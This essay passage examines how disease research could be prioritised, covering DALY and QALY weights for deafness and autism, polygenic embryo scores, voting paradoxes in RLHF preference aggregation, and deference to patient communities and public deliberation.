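Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, give an exact formula for 20 diseases. Some of the authors worked at Genomic Prediction, which sells such scores. For each disease they subtract the person's predicted risk from the average risk, multiply the difference by the years of life the disease costs, and add up the results:

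index = Σ (years lost to the disease) × (average risk − predicted risk)

For example, suppose heart disease takes six years off a person's life and the average risk is 30%. An embryo with a 20% risk gains 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 years. If it also has a 2% risk of schizophrenia instead of the usual 1%, and schizophrenia takes off 12 years, it loses 0.12 years, for a net gain of 0.48 years.

This version counts only length of life, so a condition that makes people miserable without killing them hardly affects the score. A score that uses DALYs gives very different results for some traits. With a disability weight of 0.262 for autism, 80 years of being autistic would count as about 21 DALYs, the same as dying 21 years early. Each additional percentage point of autism risk would then add about 0.2 DALYs to an embryo's expected loss. Parents who see only the total wouldn't know that it includes a judgement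 about autism that many autistic people reject.

The choice of weights matters less for most of the 20 diseases, because the genetic risks for many of them are slightly correlated. When Widen and colleagues picked the person with the highest index from each group of five unrelated adults, those chosen had significantly lower rates of 15 of the diseases and not significantly higher rates of any. Picking the best of ten gained about four DALYs compared with the average. Embryos from one couple differ less than unrelated adults do, so parents should expect smaller gains. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight promises most people one to four more years of healthy life from its longevity index, but that the best of twenty embryos in the blogger's own trial gained 1.66 years.

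A score for an embryo also has to include a guess about medicine decades from now. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, the blogger Metacelsus (2026) objected that existing scores weight heart disease heavily because it kills so many people today. A boy born in 2027 probably won't have heart trouble until middle age, and treatment will probably be much better by 2072, when he turns 45. Metacelsus, who plans to use embryo selection, therefore wants the weights to allow for medical progress. If AI speeds up that progress, the weights would have to allow for more of it.

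A simple way to do this is to multiply each disease's burden by the chance that it will still be hard to treat when the child would get it. Suppose an embryo's extra risk of heart disease adds a burden of two DALYs, and there is a 75% chance of a cure in time. The burden falls to 0.5 DALYs. If an extra risk of a childhood condition adds 0.8 DALYs, with only a 10% chance of a cure in time, that burden falls to 0.72 and now counts for more than the heart disease risk.

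The reasoning is sound for an individual couple. But if Amodei is right about how soon AI will cure most diseases, cancer and heart disease would almost disappear from the score, leaving mostly traits that start early in life and that drugs don't remove, such as autism and low intelligence. The more diseases people expected AI to cure, the more a health score would depend on these contested conditions.

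### Adding up preferences

A funder could avoid disability weights by asking people which research they want and combining their answers. With three or more options, there may be no consistent way to do this. Suppose three people rank research on Alzheimer's disease, depression and deafness:

| | Top priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alzheimer's | depression | deafness |
| Ben | depression | deafness | Alzheimer's |
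| Carla | deafness | Alzheimer's | depression |

Ana and Carla put Alzheimer's above depression, and Ana and Ben put depression above deafness. But Ben and Carla put deafness above Alzheimer's. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is circular.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everyone puts cancer above warts, the group must too. Whether the group puts cancer above depression must depend only on how people compare those two, and not on what they think of deafness. And no single person's ranking can always decide the result.

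A flawed rule may still give a sensible answer most of the time, so the theorem doesn't show that there is no such thing as what a group wants, as people sometimes conclude. It also applies only to rankings, which leave out how strongly someone prefers one option to another. DALYs avoid the problem by adding numbers instead, but this assumes that a disability weight of 0.2 represents the same amount of harm for everybody.

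### How language models learn from people who disagree

Developers of language models already combine preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better answer from each pair. The developers train a reward model to predict those choices by scoring each answer, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this process to a "hidden ballot box" because it settles disagreements among the people who picked the answers without anyone choosing a voting rule.

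Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and no limits on how the reward model can score answers, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

This rule violates Arrow's condition about irrelevant options. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer an answer that recommends research on curing deafness, and 45 prefer one that recommends more schools that teach in sign language. The cure wins. Now add a clumsily worded copy of the schools answer, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. The cure beats both schools answers by 55 to 45, so it scores 55%. The original schools answer gets 45% against the cure and 100% against its copy, so it averages 72.5%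 and now comes first, even though nobody has changed their preference between it and the cure.

This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

Borda count also favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may be good for a chatbot that serves everyone. On deafness, it would tend to reward a bland answer over a firm statement that deafness is or isn't a disease. Many developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice, so a 51–49 split looks the same as a 99–1 split.

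A comparison also doesn't show how strongly people feel. When votes split evenly between two answers, the voters may not care, or they may be two camps who care enormously. In some mathematical models, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell these cases apart. The time people take to answer can also be a clue.

Reward models can even rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. They have to score answers they have never seen, so they rely on general features of answers, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that even the model with the best overall fit can make this error. The proof doesn't show that this happens often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another result, that circles like Ana, Ben and Carla's become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. People's views about diseases are probably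 more orderly than the general case, since hardly anyone would rank warts above pancreatic cancer, but circles could easily occur among conditions that people consider about equally important.

It also matters who makes the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors doesn't reflect society's preferences. Those contractors mostly compare ordinary answers, not lists of diseases, so it is hard to know how much this affects a ranking like Every Cure's. But the developers of a ranking can't assume that a model's output fairly represents what people think is important.

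Researchers have proposed alternatives with more explicit rules. MaxMin-RLHF trains a model to satisfy its least satisfied group of people as much as possible. Another method chooses at random among several answers when majority preferences form a cycle. For Ana, Ben and Carla, each disease would have a one-third chance, which a funder could treat as a third of the budget. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical method for giving a model goals other than maximizing total benefit. Developers who use these methods still have to choose the goal.

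### What people would want if they knew more

All these methods take people's preferences as they are, including those based on mistakes. Someone who has never met a deaf person may imagine deafness as silent and lonely, and rank it accordingly. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

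The case for the proposal is strong here. The weight for hearing loss rose sixfold when people read a few more words, which suggests that their original opinion was unreliable. It would be foolish to base a research agenda on views that people would give up after a little reading.

But nobody can check the result against what the better-informed people would say, because those people don't exist. An AI could report that deaf people would want a cure if they knew what music was like, or that hearing people would lose interest in a cure if they knew what signing was like. Either claim could be used to overrule the people it is about. To know what hearing is like, a deaf woman might also need to have heard for years, and that version of her might have different friends, a different first language and different wishes. It isn't clear why that version's wishes should count for more than her own.

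Yudkowsky allowed for people's extrapolated wishes to differ. He wanted the AI to act where they converged, and to need less agreement to hold back than to go ahead. This is a sensible safeguard against imposing a cure on people who don't want it. It also means the method might give no ranking for deafness, since even people who have lived both with and without hearing disagree about it.

### When a low score counts against saving a life

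The most serious objection to QALYs is that saving a disabled person can count for less than saving someone without a disability. Suppose two women aged 40 have the same cancer, and a drug would give each of them 40 more years. One is deaf. If deafness has a weight of 0.215, each of her years counts as 0.785, so saving her gains 31.4 QALYs and saving the other woman gains 40. With the weight of 0.100 for moderate intellectual disability, ten years of life for a man with Down syndrome would count as nine. Research on heart surgery for people like him would rank lower because of a disability the surgery isn't meant to change.

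The Global Burden of Disease study avoids part of this problem. It counts a deaf woman's death as the loss of all the years she could have expected to live, with no deduction for deafness. Analysts make that deduction when they calculate how much health a treatment would add.

A funder can't fix this by choosing a better weight, because the same weight determines both how much curing deafness is worth and how much less a deaf person's year counts. If deafness has a weight of 0.02, saving the deaf woman gains 39.2 QALYs, nearly as many as saving a hearing person. But curing her deafness for 40 years would then gain only 0.8 QALYs instead of 8.6, and someone who went deaf last year and wants to hear again might reasonably feel ignored.

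Congress has restricted the use of QALYs in coverage decisions and drug price negotiations, but charities and research funders can still use them to rank diseases, as Every Cure does.

The National Academies describe a fix called equal value of life years gained, which counts every added year of life the same, regardless of age or disability, and counts improvements in quality separately. Both women's 40 years then count as 40. But a drug that gives patients ten years in severe pain also counts as much as one that gives them ten comfortable years. A funder can calculate both measures and look closely at any project whose rank changes. For saving lives, equal value is clearly the better default, because few people think a deaf woman has a weaker claim to a cancer drug. It doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing or curing deafness, because that still depends on the weight given to being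 deaf.

### When a small group loses

Sums can also favour tiny benefits to huge numbers of people. A tension headache has a disability weight of 0.037, and severe multiple sclerosis has one of 0.719. If a million people have a tension headache a tenth of the time, they lose 3,700 DALYs a year. Five thousand people with severe multiple sclerosis lose 3,595. Most people would still help the second group first. An aggregator might reply that research on headaches would achieve less because they already have cheap treatments. That is true, but the reply wouldn't apply to a mild condition without a cheap treatment.

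One repair is a protected minimum. For instance, a funder could reserve a tenth of its budget for severe diseases that affect few people and distribute the rest by the sum. Because the funder has done the sum, everyone can see how many more DALYs it could avert without the minimum. If the difference is small, hardly anyone should object, and if it is enormous, the funder should probably reconsider. The funder also has to limit the number of minimums, because every patient group will have a reason to want one.

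Minimums work less well when a small group disagrees with everyone else about its own condition. If one in a thousand of the 30,660 Europeans in the weights survey grew up signing, that is about 31 people, and their answers would barely change the weight for hearing loss. A guaranteed share of the budget for deafness wouldn't help them either if the funder spent it all on a cure they didn't want, so they need some say over what the money is for.

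### When values share no scale

The last objection is that some goods can't be measured on one scale. Suppose a deaf woman can't decide between getting an implant and continuing to live mainly among people who sign. If the two lives were equally good for her, a small bonus for choosing the implant, such as a free holiday, should settle it. But she would probably still be undecided. That suggests that neither life is better and they aren't equal either, in which case no pair of numbers describes them correctly.

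Aggregators reply that people and funders make such choices anyway. A funder that spends $5 million on implants and $1 million on sign language has acted as though it knew what each was worth. But this doesn't prove that there was an exchange rate between the two before the decision, and another funder could have split the money differently without making a mistake.

A ranking program could respect this by using a range of weights instead of a single weight. It would rank one condition above another only if that order held for every weight that informed people seriously defend. With weights from 0.02 to 0.10, condition A has a burden of 200 to 1,000 DALYs, so the program would leave it unranked against B, at 600. It could still rank both below a disease with a burden of 5,000. Such a list would probably have pancreatic cancer near the top and warts near the bottom, with deafness and autism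 unranked against many conditions in between. Someone would have to decide those cases another way, and also decide whose weights were informed enough to set the range.

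## Deference to people who live with a condition and their families

A deaf woman who signs with her friends and family knows things about deafness that a hearing researcher can only guess at. She will also live with the results if research changes how many deaf people there are or how others treat them. Many disabled people conclude that those who have a condition should decide whether and how research addresses it. In *Disability and Ethical Frontiers in Genetics and Genomics Research*, Adler and Lo Tempio take a similar view of genetics and want researchers to adopt "leadership of the most impacted", a principle of the disability justice movement.

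The case for deferring to people with a condition depends partly on what they know about living with it and partly on what they stand to lose. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a funder could do that and still make the decision. Because they bear the consequences, they also have a claim to make the decision themselves, even if they may get it wrong. Doctors accept this when a patient refuses an operation that would probably help her.

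Unlike refusing an operation, though, blocking research affects everyone else with the condition. If deaf people who sign could block research on restoring hearing, a man who went deaf at sixty might lose a treatment he wanted. The people who know most about living with a condition also may not be the ones a treatment affects most. A baby born deaf will live with the results of a treatment for longer than anyone else, but she can't yet compare deaf and hearing life.

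### How a priority-setting partnership works

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit organisation, runs a procedure in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on questions for research into asthma, dementia, diabetes and other conditions. The steps below follow the Alliance's *How does a JLA PSP work?*, and the figures for autism come from *Your questions* by Autistica, the British charity that helped run the autism exercise.

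1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group, with equal representation, and agree on a plan. An adviser from the Alliance chairs it.
2. The group asks people with the condition, carers and clinicians what they want research to answer. In the autism exercise, 1,213 people sent in 3,331 questions.
3. An information specialist helps the group merge questions that overlap. This left 89 about autism.
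4. The group removes questions that existing research has already answered.
5. A wide range of people vote on the rest. For autism, 1,266 people voted on the 40 questions that respondents had submitted most often, and 25 went forward.
6. Patients, carers and clinicians discuss the shortlist at a workshop and agree on a top ten. About 30 people attend, according to Cochrane's *James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*.
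7. The group publishes the top ten and promotes it to researchers and funders.

The workshop is the best part of the procedure, because people have to explain their priorities to others who disagree. But clinicians have about a third of the seats, so this is only partial deference to people who have the condition. A small subgroup's question can also easily drop out before anyone votes, because the procedure counts how often people submit each question. The survey asks for questions, so someone who thinks nobody should research the causes of autism has no direct way to say so.

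### What autistic people ask for and what funders pay for

The first question in the autism top ten was which interventions improve autistic people's mental health. Communication and language came next, followed by social care for adults and ways to reduce anxiety. "What are the causes of autism?" made the final 25 but not the top ten.

Only 23% of the participants who shaped Autistica's list of autism research priorities were autistic or strongly suspected that they were, while 52% were relatives and carers and 25% were professionals. In *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?*, Cage, Crompton and colleagues (2024) point out that Autistica didn't report the results by group, so readers can't tell whether autistic people and their parents wanted the same things. For their own study, Cage and colleagues surveyed only autistic adults, 225 in total, who ranked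 25 topics that autistic co-researchers had helped to choose.

| Topic | Put it in their top three | Put it in their bottom three |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and well-being | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| Identification and diagnosis | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| Services and support | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Genetics and biology | 6.7% | 38.2% |
| Treatments and interventions | 4.0% | 60.9% |
| Causes | 2.7% | 66.2% |

Wording probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two exercises over treatment. Three of Autistica's first four questions are about which interventions work. Cage and colleagues gave applied behaviour analysis as an example of a treatment, and many autistic adults object to it because therapists have used it to train children to seem less autistic. Someone can want treatment for anxiety but not for autism, and a ranking program with one entry for "autism" can't record that preference.

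Funders have spent very differently. In 2016, the year of the top ten, 64% of British autism research funding went to biology, 20% to treatments and 1% to services, according to the Office of Autism Research Coordination's *2016 International Autism Spectrum Disorder Research Portfolio Analysis Report* (2019). One unusually large grant raised biology's share that year, and laboratory work is expensive. By number of projects, the shares were 37% for biology and 10% for services. Funders had chosen many of these projects before the top ten came out, so the mismatch doesn't show that they ignored the list.

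The mismatch has persisted in the United States. The charity Autism Speaks calculates that biology and causes received 54% of autism funding from three federal health agencies in 2024, and that the pattern continued through 2026. It cautions that the NIH, which supplies most of this money, exists largely to do basic science, and that nearly half the biology grants also cover conditions that often accompany autism. Some of that work may help with the problems autistic adults put first. In September 2025 the NIH launched a $50 million programme that uses machine learning, among other methods, to study what contributes to autism and how to improve treatments and services.

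Funding for dyslexia research in Britain is even more lopsided. *What Are the Research Priorities for the Dyslexia Community* reports that 78% of the money went to biology, brain and cognition and 0.6% to services. This suggests that the imbalance comes mostly from how research funding works, not from a particular view of autism.

A top-ten list of research priorities can still change what a sympathetic funder does. Autistica writes in *Your research priorities* that the list has influenced its research ever since. But funders can also use such a list to justify existing plans. The European research programme AIMS-2-TRIALS advertises in *How You Benefit* that its work matches 13 of the community's top 25 priorities, including the causes of autism.

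### Spectrum 10K

In August 2021, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge launched Spectrum 10K, a £3 million study that aimed to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people and their families. They paused recruitment less than three weeks later. Scientific American reported that critics complained the team hadn't properly consulted autistic people, and feared that others would use the data to try to cure or eradicate autism. Kieran Rose, who supported a boycott, worried that the study could lead to a prenatal test, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *If genetic therapy could cure or eradicate autism* (2021).

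The leaders of Spectrum 10K said none of them supported seeking a cure or prevention, according to the Health Research Authority's *Concerns about Spectrum 10K*. The authority, which oversees research ethics in Britain, reviewed the study for months and upheld its approval, as The Transmitter's *Spectrum 10K gets green light from ethics agency* reported. Neither the leaders' statement nor the review resolved the main worry, because the researchers couldn't control how companies that sell embryo scores would use their findings.

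In the Autism Research Centre's *What the Spectrum 10K Consultation Taught Us*, Baron-Cohen said that his team had consulted a dozen autistic people and relatives before the launch, which he described as standard at the time. An independent company then consulted more than 500 autistic people, parents and carers, and found that some wanted the study to go ahead and others firmly opposed it. The team considered making DNA samples optional and letting autistic people decide who could use the data. In January 2025 it closed the study instead, saying that larger databases now existed.

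Autistic Ltd's *Closing Spectrum 10K* (2025) called the closure a victory, but a reader replied that researchers could still use other databases. SPARK (2026), an American study, for example, has enrolled 173,540 autistic people, more than 17 times Spectrum 10K's target. The opponents stopped one DNA collection but not the research they feared, and the autistic people who had wanted to take part in Spectrum 10K lost their chance.

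Deferring to a group doesn't settle what to do when its members disagree like this. Letting each person decide whether to give DNA is enough for most medical studies, but not here, because findings from volunteers' DNA could help parents select against embryos with the same variants, even if other autistic people object. But giving a veto to anyone who might be affected would stop nearly all genetic research, including research that most people with a condition want.

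### Parents of people with profound autism

The disagreement is sharpest over people with profound autism, who need lifelong care and usually speak very little, have a severe intellectual disability, or both. Some of their parents want treatment for autism itself. A mother whose adult son hits his head against walls and can't tell anyone what hurts may care much more about stopping him from hurting himself than about public attitudes to autism.

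Surveys of autistic adults provide little information about her son. Autistica reports that one in four autistic people speak few or no words, but only six of the 225 people in the Scottish survey answered with a supporter's help. Cage and colleagues offered paper copies to organisations that support autistic adults, but none accepted.

Baron-Cohen said he would never take part in research that could "treat autism", because autism is core to who a person is. Many autistic adults would welcome that promise, but in making it he sides with them against parents who want such research. He added that people with learning disabilities and severe communication difficulties need more support. The mother could reply that she wants both the support and the treatment.

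Much of this conflict comes from using the word "autism" for very different lives. A funder can pay for research on speech and self-injury in people with profound autism without trying to change an autistic engineer who likes how her mind works. The conflict is harder to avoid in genetics. Research on the causes of profound autism might lead to a treatment, but it might also improve prenatal tests, and a genetic score based on everyone with an autism diagnosis would be little help to parents in predicting which kind of life their child would have.

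### A gene therapy for deafness

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, on April 23, 2026, according to the health department's announcement, *FDA Approves First-Ever Gene Therapy for Treatment of Genetic Hearing Loss* (HHS, 2026). It is for people with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene, whose inner ears detect sound but don't make otoferlin, a protein needed to pass the signal to the brain. A surgeon puts a working copy of the gene into the inner ear.

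The trial included 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years. Hearing improved in 80% of the 20 whose results the FDA could assess. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that with longer follow-up, 42% could hear normally, including whispers, and that the manufacturer, Regeneron, will provide the drug free in the United States. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval. To keep it, Regeneron may have to show that the improvement lasts and helps with speech and quality of life.

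A child doesn't have to have the therapy very young. The FDA's approval covers adults too, and two 16-year-olds in the trial benefited, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *First FDA-Approved Gene Therapy for Congenital Deafness Paves New Treatment Pathways*. But gaining hearing at 16 can't replace years of hearing speech in early childhood, and the FDA warns that late diagnosis can cause lasting language delays. Parents who wait until their daughter can decide for herself are therefore making part of the decision for her.

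By August, a Milwaukee hospital had treated two children with the approved drug, according to WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026). OTOF accounts for only 2% to 8% of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms, but companies are moving on to more common forms. The French company Sensorion dropped its own OTOF treatment, according to Jensen's *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy* (2026). In September, French regulators let it begin a trial for deafness linked to GJB2, a much more common cause. The first patients are due in early 2027, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026).

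Deaf organisations have argued about a similar choice before, over cochlear implants. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, the main American organisation of deaf people, condemned the FDA's decision to allow the implants for children. In 2000 it accepted them as one option among several and respected parents' right to make an informed choice, while still urging families to sign. The World Federation of the Deaf campaigns for deaf children to have sign language from birth. A child who has gene therapy can still learn to sign, and signing protects her if the treatment fails, as it did for about one child in five in the trial.

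In CBS News' *Toddler born deaf can hear after gene therapy trial breakthrough*, the parents of a British toddler in the Otarmeni trial called it "absolutely mind-blowing" to see her hear. Parents who enrolled a child probably wanted the child to hear, so their delight shows little about what parents of deaf children want in general.

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom have never known a deaf adult. The parents know their child and will raise her, but deaf adults know what growing up deaf is like. It seems reasonable for parents to make the decision after hearing from deaf adults as well as surgeons. Regeneron may have to show results on quality of life, and deaf people should also have a say in how researchers measure it. If the questionnaire counts only spoken conversations, a child who signs fluently will look worse off than she is.

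### Speaking for someone who can't

The autism partnership asked parents to speak for people who were too young, too isolated or unable to communicate what they needed. Parents are usually the best available source on what makes their child happy or distressed, but they also have needs of their own, which can be hard to separate from the child's. How to support and educate parents came sixth on Autistica's list, while autistic adults in Scotland ranked support for family members 19th of 25. The samples and wording differ, but parents' larger numbers probably explain part of the difference.

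Autistic adults who speak fluently could also serve as representatives. They may understand better than a parent why a supermarket is unbearable, but they may never have needed help to eat or wash. A funder should probably consult both groups, and ask parents about their child's needs separately from their own.

It should also try harder to ask the person. In the Scottish survey, 47 people used an easy-read version with pictures and simpler language, so a standard questionnaire would probably have missed some of them. Someone who can't discuss research priorities may still be able to show whether a room is too loud or a treatment makes her miserable.

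### People who are missing from the group

People who hated having a condition may no longer be in the group that a funder consults. Suppose 1,000 people have a condition and 200 find it unbearable. If 150 of those 200 get treatment and leave the group, 50 of the remaining 850, or about 6%, will say it is unbearable, instead of 20%. Someone who lost her hearing at fifty and got an implant is unlikely to join a deaf club, and she may not think of herself as deaf.

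Surveys can't include people who have died. Autistica cites Swedish data showing that autistic adults without an intellectual disability are over nine times more likely than other people to kill themselves. These deaths are a reason not to treat contented survivors as the whole group. They don't show that the people who died wanted a cure for autism, since bullying and isolation may have made their lives unbearable.

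Anorexia is a hard case for deference because a condition can affect a person's judgement about it. Some people with anorexia value their thinness and refuse treatment, and after recovering are grateful that someone overruled them. But psychiatrists once made similar claims about gay people's judgement, so discounting a group's opinion requires better evidence than its members' disagreement with doctors. Testimony from people who have recovered is good evidence in the case of anorexia, and a funder could look for similar testimony about other conditions.

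### People not yet born

Research that begins now may mostly affect people who don't exist yet. Commenters on *The vision of Bill Thurston*, an essay about a mathematician born without depth perception, discussed how to consider such people. One thought that the law on editing embryos should depend on what the children would later say. If 99% of people whose parents had made them deaf were happy about it, but only 8% of those made blind were, this commenter would probably allow edits that cause deafness and ban those that cause blindness. The essay's writer objected that sighted people would then be guessing at blind children's opinions, and wondered whether blind people should decide instead.

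Blind and deaf people living now are better guides to life with their condition than guesswork, even if self-reports of well-being may be unreliable. But their knowledge will go out of date. A deaf child born in 2035 may have excellent live captions everywhere, and perhaps fewer deaf friends.

People's later opinions also depend on what others chose for them. A girl who grows up deaf among signers will probably be glad to be deaf, but if she had been treated as a baby, she would probably be glad to hear. Her future opinion therefore doesn't settle which choice to make. Such opinions are more useful for ruling out choices that most people would regret.

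### What an AI system would do differently

Every Cure's index gives deafness a score for lost quality of life without input from deaf people on whether they want a drug. Before ranking a condition, a system that followed this view would check whether people with the condition disagree about it, and over which remedies. If they did, the system would leave the condition unranked and refer it to a process that those people run, such as a partnership with more seats for them. The threshold for a referral could be low, because a referral would only require someone to ask them, but the threshold for stopping research should be much higher.

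A language model could help with this process by sorting 3,331 questions in minutes, but merging them involves judgement. "How can I get through a day in a noisy office?" could end up under treatments for sensitivity to sound or under changes to workplaces. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) shows how the choice of definition affects a system that analyses medical records. Developers using a medical definition of disability would have the system look for conditions and impairments, while those using a social definition would have it look for functional limitations and barriers around the person. People who submitted questions should therefore be able to see where the model put their questions and object.

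Asking a model to play a deaf or autistic person would be a poor substitute for consulting real people. It has learned mostly from people who write, so it would poorly represent the man who hits his head against walls and has written nothing. Large research datasets have gaps too. SPARK includes many more autistic children than adults, and families supplied much of its information.

Developers could choose the group by starting with the different ways a condition affects people. For deafness, they would need people who sign, people with implants, people who lost their hearing late, people who have had gene therapy, and parents of deaf children. They should recruit through clinics and schools as well as campaign groups, pay participants, and publish each subgroup's answers separately so that a majority of parents can't obscure what deaf people said. Developers would still choose whom to invite,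 but anyone left out could see the list and complain.

Even a well-chosen group can say only what research on its own condition should do. Deaf people may know best whether to spend a grant on gene therapy or on schools that teach in sign language, but few of them know how deafness compares with profound autism or severe depression. Each group also has an interest in getting a larger share of the budget, so someone else has to divide it.

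## Deference to public deliberation

The public has a better claim than any one patient group to divide a research budget among conditions, because taxpayers fund much medical research and nearly everyone eventually becomes a patient. But most people know little about most diseases, so a poll would mainly collect their guesses. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, suggested asking what people would choose after they had learned the facts and listened to one another.

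### Well-ordered science

In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) call science well-ordered if it aims at goals that people would endorse in democratic deliberation. The participants would have to be well informed and "committed to engagement with the needs and aspirations of others". They would also have to represent every human point of view, according to *Kitcher sample essay*, a teaching text on his later work. Kitcher contrasts this with "vulgar democracy", in which people vote according to the preferences they already have.

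Public deliberation differs from adding up people's existing preferences because participants revise their preferences as they learn more. They respect what others want and try to reach a consensus on which problems to address and how much weight to give each, as *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology explains. For example, a hearing man might want to spend heavily on curing deafness because he imagines it as lonely, then reconsider when he learns from deaf adults that many of them were lonely only until they met other signers. A deaf woman who opposes such research might change her mind about part of it after meeting someone who lost his hearing, his job and most of his friends at sixty.

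Reiss and Kitcher think a well-ordered agenda would at least follow a "fair-share" principle. If two diseases are about equally tractable, one that causes twice as much suffering should get about twice as much money. They measure suffering mostly in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which works well enough for malaria. For deafness, much of the disagreement is about how much suffering there is, and participants would have to settle that before they could apply the principle.

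The main difficulty with Kitcher's ideal is that the deliberation is imaginary. Nobody can gather every point of view, so nobody knows what the participants would decide. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons justify adopting the ideal. One reason to doubt it is that people have no say in an imagined conversation, let alone the equal say that democracy gives them. Still, a funder can use the ideal to spot bad procedures. A funder that has never spoken to a deaf person knows it is far from the ideal, even if it can't tell what the ideal agenda would be.

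### If an AI already knew what people wanted

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to work out what Kitcher's participants would decide. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider this possibility in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is already more accurate and efficient than human researchers, but still want people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. They would give public institutions and affected communities authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers authority over hypotheses and methods.

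One objection to deferring to public deliberation is that a perfect AI would know our values. At present, the people whom research affects have little say in what scientists and funders decide to study. If an AI combined everyone's preferences, its choices might serve the public better, and people would seem to have little reason to insist on choosing for themselves.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that an AI might predict people's values perfectly, and they welcome systems that propose research agendas. But in their view, people work out what they care about partly by arguing with each other, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered, and a choice gets its authority from that process. They compare this to an election, in which announcing an AI's prediction of the winner wouldn't replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain.

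The comparison is convincing about authority, since a forecast that a candidate will win doesn't make her mayor, but less so about what patients need. A woman with pancreatic cancer probably doesn't mind who authorised the research that saves her, and hardly anyone would have voted against it. Authority matters more for contested conditions, because some people will lose the argument and need a reason to accept the result. A deaf man who loses a public debate about funding can find out who decided and why, and try to persuade them next year, which he can't do with a forecast of his own opinion.

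Heidari and Mohseni draw on Kitcher, but their reply reveals a weakness in his definition of well-ordered science. If the right agenda is the one that ideal participants *would* choose, a perfect simulation of them could supply it, and science could be well-ordered without anyone meeting. To rule this out, they must require real people to deliberate, though they admit that real people can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests.

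Public deliberation can still draw on better proposals from an AI, but people should set the standards for judging those proposals, adopt them only for reasons they can state, and keep the power to reject them. They should also override the AI openly, so that others can challenge them. When a researcher pursues the question an AI ranked first, nobody can see whether the researcher really chose it, so a named person should answer for each choice. Every Cure's model returned only a number when it scored deafness. Under this rule, someone at Every Cure would have to defend that score.

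### The cost of going slower

Insisting that people lead research could also cost lives, if AI working alone would cure a disease years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni make four replies:

1. Doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. Researchers would label the finding as verified but not yet understood.
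2. Using something that nobody understands has its own cost, because people lose the ability to foresee and correct the consequences.
3. In the extreme case, humanity's survival depends on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.
4. In an emergency, researchers may put speed before understanding. The stakes must be exceptional, the affected people or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose what they skipped, and explaining the results must get priority later.

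They concede that a cost remains, because money spent on explaining results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. The first reply is the strongest, since it lets patients have the drug. The third has little bearing on any single drug, since society wouldn't collapse if nobody knew exactly how lithium works.

These replies mostly defend human understanding, but deliberating about priorities causes a delay of its own. If a research programme would save 10,000 lives a year and a funder holds it up for a year while a public assembly meets, about 10,000 people would die who could have lived. The funder can avoid most of these deaths by starting at once on diseases that almost everyone wants cured, such as pancreatic cancer, and asking the assembly only about contested conditions. Few of those are deadly, but delay can still do harm, because a deaf baby whose parents want a treatment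 that doesn't exist yet can't get back the years of hearing she misses.

### How Britain decides what parents may test for

Britain's public fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), makes judgements like these one condition at a time. Parents there can test embryos for a genetic condition only if the HFEA decides that it is serious. The list in its *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions* has grown to more than 2,000.

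A clinic applies on behalf of a family, and a committee of HFEA members usually decides within two to three months. An independent expert reviews the application. The charity Genetic Alliance UK describes how the condition affects patients and families, and anyone who knows the condition can email comments. Members then follow HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025) and ask whether there is a particular risk that the embryo has the abnormality, whether a person with it is likely enough to develop the condition, and whether the condition is serious. They can authorise the test, refuse it or ask for more information, and they must give reasons.

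Lay people outnumber professionals on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), by nine to four at the meeting recorded in HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026). HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) records that several committee members have said Genetic Alliance's statements are important for hearing the patients' voice.

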